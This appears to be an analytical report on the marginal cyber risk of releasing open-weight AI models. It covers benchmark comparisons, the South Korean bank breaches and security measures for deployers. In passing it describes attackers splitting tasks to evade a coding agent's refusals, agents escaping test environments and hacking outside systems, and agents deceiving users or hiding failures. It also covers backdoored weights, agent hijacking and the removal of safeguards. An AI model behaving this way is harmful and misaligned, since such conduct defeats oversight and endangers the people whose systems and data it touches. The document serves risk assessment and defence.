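The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight agent depends on what attackers could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to estimate this risk. The team of 25 came mostly from universities and non-profits but included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in openness.

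### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues assess one kind of misuse at a time. They worked through their method for the automated search for software flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor says who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack. A lone hacker and a government agency need separate answers.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, and free collections of attack tools such as Metasploit.
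3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of what open models add.** The comparison should include closed services, and the assessor should check how well their safeguards work.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They may be able to use the same models to find and repair flaws first.
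6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include guesses about how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will become.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. Seger and colleagues, who made the early case against open release, wrote one of the six, a discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open release has increased the risk.

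Assessing added risk doesn't always support open release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. The second risk was considerable because fine-tuned open image models let people without technical skills produce such images, and effective defences seemed hard to build.

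Their conclusion about software flaws depended on conditions that may no longer hold. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues' method leaves out the benefits of release and any danger that nobody has thought of yet, so it is not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model.

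### One attacker, three models

Suppose a criminal with modest skills and $1,000 wants to steal customer records from small firms like the online shop. In autumn 2026, they could open an account with a closed service or download either GLM-5.2, released in June, or the newer GLM-5.3.

Some of the risk would exist without these models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. A criminal with modest skills probably can't, so a capable agent would help the criminal more than it would help an expert.

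Closed services have the strongest models but also put the most obstacles in the way of using them. OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Providers can also refuse requests or close accounts. These obstacles are imperfect, partly because providers can't easily tell misuse from honest security work.

An older open model may be good enough for an attacker, and it comes with no monitoring. In *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security researcher describes testing models on flaws their team had already found in real systems, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better on these tests than the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

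Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford more attempts can reach more victims. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the approximate cost of one long simulated attack using 100 million tokens:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | 21 |
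| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | $1.19 | 840 |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who rented hardware to run a private copy might pay more or less. DeepSeek V4 Pro also made less progress per run than the others.

To estimate what the newest open model adds, the assessor has to compare it with the attacker's best alternative. Suppose an attacker targets 100 small firms and would break into ten with the newest open model or four with the older one. With the closed model, the attacker could break into 60, but the provider would close the account after three breaches. The best alternative is therefore the older open model, and the new release adds six victims.

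If the provider never noticed, the attacker could breach 60 firms with the closed model, and the open release would add nothing. If no older open model existed, the attacker's best alternative would be the closed model, and the release would add seven victims. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends partly on how well other companies protect their closed models.

### When small additions accumulate

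Each released model becomes part of the existing risk against which people judge the next one. Bengio and colleagues warned that many small increases in risk can add up this way. Three releases from the summer of 2026 show how quickly this can happen.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 32%. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Comparing each model only with the previous one shows increases of 8 and 22 points, but the total increase from GLM-5.2 in June was 30 points in about two months. Z.ai ran the last test itself, so the GLM-5.3 score may not be strictly comparable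 with the others.

The framework can accommodate this objection because Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as the present one. An assessor could ask what attackers could do if nobody had released a strong open model in the past year.

The right comparison depends on who is making the decision. A single developer can't undo its rivals' releases, so it can reasonably ask what its own model would add to them. A government that sets rules for all developers can affect all their releases, so it should consider the combined effect. If every developer reasons that a rival will soon release something similar, each release may look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

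Defences accumulate too. When someone repairs a flaw in widely used software, every later model has one fewer flaw to exploit on the machines that install the repair. The total risk rises only if attackers' abilities grow faster than defenders make repairs.

### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding a closed model with scores similar to the open model's and checking how much earlier it came out. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model, was behind older American models such as GPT-5 at hacking and software tasks that required an agent.

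In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested it in five fields, including hacking, and combined the results with a method that educators use to grade exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's converted scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference multiplies them by about 13. If a task's difficulty equals DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability, that model has a 50% chance of solving it, and GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

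DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included private ones that the model could not have seen in training. On difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap also depends on the task:

| Open model | Tester | Abilities tested | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
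|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers its evidence from long attacks weaker because it had fewer of these tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

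An open model only four months behind the leaders may be much less capable, because hacking ability can rise sharply in that time. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. Attackers could gain a lot when open models catch up after jumps like these.

### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens.

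Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten.

One success in ten runs gives only a very rough estimate of Kimi K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

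On a real network, 21 failed attempts might alert the victim. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers had also built in a route to the goal. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The online shop's network could fit that description.

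The two institutes also ran ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they choose on the target. The leading American models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 still scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the targeted program.

Both comparisons favour the closed models because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer gets the models with the safeguards on. The results therefore show how far Moonshot AI trailed its competitors, but not how much better a criminal would have done with a closed account, because the provider might have blocked the attack at an early step.

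### Did GLM-5.3 close the gap?

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. They concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, slightly below Mythos Preview's 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 72% chance of at least one working attack with GLM-5.3 and 78% with Mythos Preview.

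A US government assessment supports much of what Anthropic found. On 17 September, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues noted in Anthropic's report. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models.

The two findings are consistent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so a model that matched Mythos Preview would be about four months behind. By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On CyberGym, another security benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%. eWeek took these figures from Z.ai.

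Later tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 seems further behind in long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which an agent had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In an assessment with different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten.

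*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another of Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had put into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that they examined, code that the model remembered from training had contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed, but this wouldn't help an attacker find a flaw that has been in the program from the start. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it may inflate the scores of both open-weight and closed models.

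The gap has narrowed outside hacking too. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

Both open-weight and closed models have continued to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 in Moonshot AI's own exploit test, so the July assessment understates what attackers can now download. A reasonable estimate for September 2026 is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months in hacking ability, with a smaller gap on some exploit-writing tasks and probably a larger one on long attacks.

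### The South Korean breaches

At the end of September 2026, several South Korean banks discovered that someone had stolen customers' data. Within two weeks, regulators had linked suspected AI-driven attacks to 16 financial firms and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The stolen data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers.

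Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). ARTEX can automatically scan a system for flaws and plan a route into it, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The House committees, citing public reports, wrote that the tool was open-source and powered by a DeepSeek model.

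After several South Korean banks were hacked, President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the attackers had used AI agents and that people without special skills could now hack easily. Police opened a full-scale investigation, according to CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the breaches the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Officials had found 33 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but a week after the breaches came to light nobody had identified the attacker.

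If the reports are right, an attacker used an open model to help find ways into real companies, which is the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues lacked in 2024. The case is much weaker evidence that releasing the model's weights caused the breaches.

Public accounts do not establish which DeepSeek model the attacker used or how much of the work the model did. In tools of this kind, ordinary software runs the scans, and the model usually reads each result and chooses what to try next. A person may also have chosen the targets and corrected the model's mistakes.

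It is also unclear whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's online service. If the attacker used the online service, the attack did not depend on open weights.

An older model might well have been enough. By 8 October, regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them (23%). About 25,000 customers were affected at Shinhan Bank, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, which suggests that each bank's own weaknesses mattered a lot. DeepSeek also did not make the open model that NIST rated best at hacking that month.

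The researcher's tests of GLM-5.1 also show that an open model from the spring could already exploit at least one real weakness at a large bank, although the Korean banks may have had different weaknesses.

A closed model could probably have done the technical work, since the best closed models outperformed every open model in the simulated attacks. It is harder to say whether its provider would have allowed the attack. Investigators could learn more by running ARTEX with several models against copies of the breached systems, first with the closed models' safeguards on and then with them off.

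The breaches would also need to be compared with a baseline, because South Korean financial firms had lost customer data before, including in a 2025 breach at Lotte Card. AI may have mattered most by letting one attacker target many firms in a short time, which a count of stolen records doesn't measure.

### Attacks with closed models

Attackers have used closed models for similar work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. They got past the model's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be testing defences.

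This case shows that keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent serious misuse. But monitoring let Anthropic notice the attacks, ban the accounts and warn the victims. An attacker running a private copy would have faced none of these measures.

Closed models have also caused harm when no attacker was involved. Besides the agent that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, Anthropic's agents got out of test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). These incidents are evidence against the idea that closed models are safe, but they are little help in predicting which model a criminal would choose. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any of these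 agents had escaped its operators' control on its own.

Counting known attacks is an unreliable way to compare open and closed models. A closed provider can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, although it can also withhold embarrassing cases. When an attacker uses a private copy of an open model, investigators usually learn which model it was only if the attacker leaves traces, as happened in South Korea. The public record therefore probably misses a larger share of attacks with open models than with closed ones.

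### What open release adds for defenders

The same comparison applies to the benefits of release as to the risks. If the online shop uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in its website, the release helped only if the shop couldn't have found it with a closed service, an older open model or an ordinary scanner.

Open models add most for defenders who can't use closed models, as Hugging Face found in July. A company with no secret material and good access to a closed model gains less from them.

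Low prices help defenders with small budgets. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, a small firm could check about 45 parts of its system with DeepSeek for the price of checking one with Claude, as long as DeepSeek was good enough.

Defenders also have better access to their own systems, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and this advantage doesn't depend on the model. The shop can give an agent its full source code and let it search for weeks without fear of discovery, while an attacker often has to work from outside.

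But the shop has to repair what it finds, and an attacker needs only one flaw that it missed. The Korean regulators' findings give reason to doubt that defenders will invest enough in advance. Many banks acted after the breaches. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) describes them hiring specialists and using AI tools to test their systems, as demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by 3% in 11 days.

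AISI describes the time before open models catch up with closed ones as a short window for defenders to prepare. According to Axios, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first but planned to delay the public release of the weights by only two weeks for more safety testing.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw in the shop's server software on the first day of early access. The software's maker publishes a fix 30 days later, and the shop takes another 30 days to install it. With a two-week delay before open release, attackers would have the model for 46 days while the shop was still exposed. With a four-month delay, the shop would have installed the fix two months before attackers got the model.

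## Can the organisation running the agent contain the harm?

A deployer can stop a compromised model from doing much damage by limiting what the agent can do. The same limits work on open and closed models, so some people argue that careful deployment makes the choice between them less important. How far this is true depends on what jobs companies give their agents and how many companies set these limits.

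### What companies use open-weight models for

The House committees' November 2026 report describes how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models. All three gave the committees documents and briefings, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But the models still process text from strangers, which could include attempts to hijack them. If one in 100,000 of the support cases and calls contained such an attempt, the summarising model would process two or three a day.

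The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

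These volumes are a poor measure of how much harm a compromised model could do. A model that summarises a phone call only has to read a transcript and write a paragraph. If someone hijacked it, it could mislead Airbnb's staff, but it couldn't refund a booking unless Airbnb had connected it to a tool for that. Coding agents usually have much more access. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that such an agent inherits the privileges of the developer who runs it, which may include access to source code and passwords.

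### How a model's origin disappears

Anysphere trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, further on code and sold it under its own name as Composer 2. Anysphere's technical report names Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). But the House committees say the connection became public only after an independent developer identified it.

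The online shop could be several steps further from the original model:

1. A software company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and gives it a new name.
2. The company sells access to the renamed model as a service, without publishing the altered weights.
3. A second company builds a customer-support product on that service.
4. The shop buys the support product.

Each buyer deals only with the previous seller, and the original developer may not know the buyers exist. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so there were no invoices to trace. Download figures are not much more useful for tracking use. The committees report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading platform for open models over the previous year, but one download can serve millions of customers, while a thousand others are used only for testing.

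A shop that buys a product like this can lose the main security advantage of open weights without gaining the secrecy of closed ones. Its supplier keeps the weights private, so the shop can't inspect them or compare them with the original. An attacker who works out which model the product started from can download that model and practise attacks on it, although the supplier's fine-tuning would make this practice less reliable. A backdoor in the original might survive the fine-tuning, as happened in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. The supplier can at least monitor use and correct the model for all its customers.

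Buyers may also assume that a local supplier trained its own model. Constantin reports that Sarvam, an Indian lab with backing to build a sovereign model, faced criticism in November for reselling DeepSeek. An AI bill of materials, which the committees recommend, would let the shop see what it had bought, provided every seller in the chain filled it in honestly.

### What ordinary security measures can do

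In November 2026, alongside the Lazarus study, Microsoft published security advice in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). The main measures Pogorelec lists are giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolation, restricting their outbound network traffic, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and comparing the weights with those of the declared original model before deployment and after every update.

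Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had given similar advice in May, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They also recommended monitoring agents continuously and introducing them gradually, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

The agencies also suggest considering whether an agent is needed at all. If most of the shop's emails are about where a parcel is, the shop could offer a tracking page instead, which no one can hijack with a persuasive email.

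**Minimal permissions.** The shop gave its agent access to every customer's record because any customer might write in. But a short conventional program can read the sender's address, fetch that customer's orders and pass only those to the model. A hijacked or backdoored agent would then have no other customer's data to leak. Customers who write from a different address would have to wait for a member of staff.

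Limiting the agent's permissions protects against backdoors, hijacking and jailbreaks, because it works whatever made the model misbehave. It doesn't stop a user who only wants forbidden text, such as attack code, because the model needs no permissions to write that.

**Isolated execution.** The agent runs commands when it unpacks attachments and reissues invoices. The shop can run them on a temporary virtual machine that contains only the files for the current job, then delete the machine. A malicious command could damage those files but couldn't reach the customer database, unless the shop had left a database password on the machine. Isolation can also fail, as it did during the July incident, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment meant to contain them.

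**Restricted outbound traffic.** The shop can let the agent's machine contact only a short list of addresses, such as the courier and the payment company. Many of the backdoors researchers have planted would then fail at the first step, because their commands download a program from the attacker's server. A command that deletes files would still work, since it needs no connection.

Email is harder to restrict because the agent has to reply to customers, and the mail system treats a hijacker like any other customer. If the agent can read other people's records, it can include them in a reply to the hijacker. A list of approved websites would not prevent this, nor would it stop a jailbreaker from reading the agent's answer in the chat window. Restricting traffic therefore works best when the agent also has minimal permissions.

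Microsoft recommends human approval for actions such as running commands or changing permissions. The approval screen has to show the exact command, because a hijacked agent may describe it as something harmless. In most scenarios in the Gray Swan competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent concealed what it had done.

A reviewer who must approve the agent's actions can block any they recognise as harmful, whether it came from a backdoor, a hijacking or a jailbreak. But people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. A shop assistant might also be unable to tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

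**Logging.** A log seldom prevents the first theft, but it can help the shop notice an attack, stop the next one and tell the affected customers. Hugging Face needed its log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had touched. The program around the model should write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it. Logging matters more for a self-hosted model, because no outside provider is watching for suspicious use.

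**Provenance checks at each update.** Comparing the weights and chat template with the official release exposes altered copies, but not a backdoor that was in the release from the start. It doesn't stop hijacking or jailbreaks, which work on unaltered models. Microsoft warns that an intruder could also use a stolen account or a storage system to change a company's own models. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes Microsoft researchers' concern that agents often run unattended with privileged access.

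An organisation running an agent also has to check the software around the model, which can be malicious even if the model's weights are flawless. In November 2026, two malicious releases of agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building agents, appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python software. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub as soon as Python started, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026).

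Waiting a week before installing each new version would give others time to discover a poisoned release. It would also leave known flaws unpatched for another week, so an organisation might reasonably delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes at once.

The table shows how each measure affects the four routes to harm.

| Measure | Backdoor | Hijacking | Jailbreak | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
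| Minimal permissions | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage, but not harmful text | No effect |
| Isolated execution | Contains commands | Contains commands | Contains commands | No effect |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Blocks downloads and some leaks | Blocks downloads and some leaks | Blocks downloads, but not chat replies | No effect |
| Human approval | Stops actions that look harmful | Stops actions that look harmful | Stops actions that look harmful | No effect |
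| Logging | Helps detection and recovery | Helps detection and recovery | Helps detection and recovery | No effect |
| Provenance checks | Catch altered copies | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### The same trigger in two agents

Suppose the shop's model contains a backdoor like those in the Lazarus study. When a certain phrase appears in an email, the model outputs a command to download and run the attacker's program. The agent's permissions determine what happens next.

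The shop could set up either a drafting agent or an acting agent. A drafting agent receives one email from a customer and that customer's orders, and writes a reply for an employee to check. An acting agent can read the whole database, run commands, send email and reach any website.

| | Drafting agent | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the trigger causes | A strange line of code appears in a draft | The server downloads and runs the attacker's program |
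| Customer data at risk | The sender's own orders | Every customer's record |
| Who is likely to notice | The employee who reads the draft | Perhaps nobody, until the data turns up elsewhere |
| Recovery | Delete the draft and replace the model | Rebuild the server, change every password and warn every customer |

An attacker who knew that the shop used a drafting agent would plant a different backdoor. For example, the model might add a link to a fake payment page to every reply from a certain date. Employees who trusted the drafts might send some without checking the link. If the shop answers 300 emails a day and takes a day to notice, up to 300 customers could receive the link. That is a serious fraud, but the acting agent could expose all the shop's customers, perhaps 50,000 people, in a few minutes.

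For this shop, the agent's permissions could matter more than the choice of model. In *AgentCanary*'s tests with high-priority instructions, the average unsafe rate was about 25% for open models and 3% for closed ones, so choosing a typical closed model would make a successful hijacking about eight times less likely. Limiting the agent to one customer's orders, instead of 50,000 customers' records, would make the largest possible leak 50,000 times smaller. The shop can do both, and a model that resists hijacking helps more when the agent needs broad access.

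The shop could also introduce the agent gradually, first having it draft replies, then letting it send routine ones, and later letting it order cheap replacements without approval. This would reveal ordinary mistakes while they were still easy to correct. However, months of good behaviour are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because its trigger may not have appeared yet. The shop should base each new permission on how much harm the agent could do with it, as well as on the agent's record.

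### Who learns of a flaw, and who can fix it

Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a popular model leak data. If the model is closed, the researcher can tell the provider, which can fix the problem for every customer at once. But customers depend on the provider to act, and may not learn that their data was at risk.

If the model is open, the researcher can tell its developer, but the developer has no list of everyone who runs it. Alibaba, for example, has no contract with Airbnb that it could use to send a warning. A public warning would reach more deployers, but it would also tell attackers which phrase to use. The researcher could first warn a few large hosting companies privately, but that would miss most of the people who had downloaded the weights themselves.

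| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a private warning | The provider | The developer and any deployers the researcher can identify |
| Who can change the model | The provider | The developer, or any deployer with the skill |
| When deployers get the fix | When the provider makes the change | When each deployer installs it |
| What a deployer can do meanwhile | Cut permissions, filter inputs or switch models | The same, or return to an earlier copy of the weights |

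A skilled deployer of an open model can study the fault, fine-tune its own copy and test the result the same day, without waiting for the developer. The shop has nobody who could do this, but it can still add the trigger phrase to its email filter or turn off the agent's tools within minutes of hearing the warning.

Derived products take longer to fix. Suppose the original developer publishes corrected weights after 14 days. The company that sells the renamed model needs 30 days to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, and the support product's maker needs another 10 days to check the new version. The shop could then install the fix after 54 days at the earliest. It might not know to turn off the agent in the meantime, because the warning would name a model it had never heard of.

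Replacing the model may take even longer. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. A company can shorten this delay by keeping a tested alternative ready, as Hugging Face now advises defenders to do. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has given no timetable.

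A flaw in an agent's software can be slow to repair even when the model is closed. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw affecting four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version. Trent explains that the agents requested the right version but never checked that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could run code on a developer's computer without the developer clicking anything. Much of this software runs on users' own machines, where a fix works only after the user installs it.

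### Why many deployers will fall short

Good figures on how many deployers take these measures are hard to find. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks, but this is one commentator's judgement rather than a survey result. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that companies will ignore security for lower initial costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

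DoorDash's answers suggest that this is too sweeping, since the company could tell the committees which model families it had approved, what they cost and how long they would take to replace. A company needs that kind of list to check its models for a newly reported flaw. But DoorDash is a large technology company, so its record-keeping is weak evidence about the average small firm.

The measures also make agents less useful. Spending one minute checking each of the 80,000 exchanges that Airbnb's assistant handles in a day would take about 170 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the riskiest 1% would take about two. That is affordable, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and the other 99% would go unchecked.

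Some agents need broad permissions to be useful. An agent that repairs servers has to run commands on them, and one that researches suppliers has to visit websites that nobody has approved in advance. Isolation and approval can reduce the danger, but organisations that deploy such agents have more reason to care which model they use and where it came from.

Small deployers also have to secure the systems they run the model on. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe real attacks on exposed AI systems, including gateways, which pass requests between applications and models. The attackers stole credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A shop that moved from a closed service to its own server could keep its customers' data away from the AI provider, but if the server were badly configured, the shop could expose that data to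 anyone who found it.

The shop could instead pay a specialist to host an open-weight model, as Airbnb does. The specialist could check the weights, filter the inputs and install fixes for all its customers, much as the provider of a closed model does. The shop would give up some privacy and independence, although it could move the same model to another host. For a small firm without security staff, this is probably safer than self-hosting.

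None of this protects outsiders from someone who runs a private copy to attack them. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that removing safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The owner of such a copy chooses the agent's permissions, approves its commands and can delete its logs.
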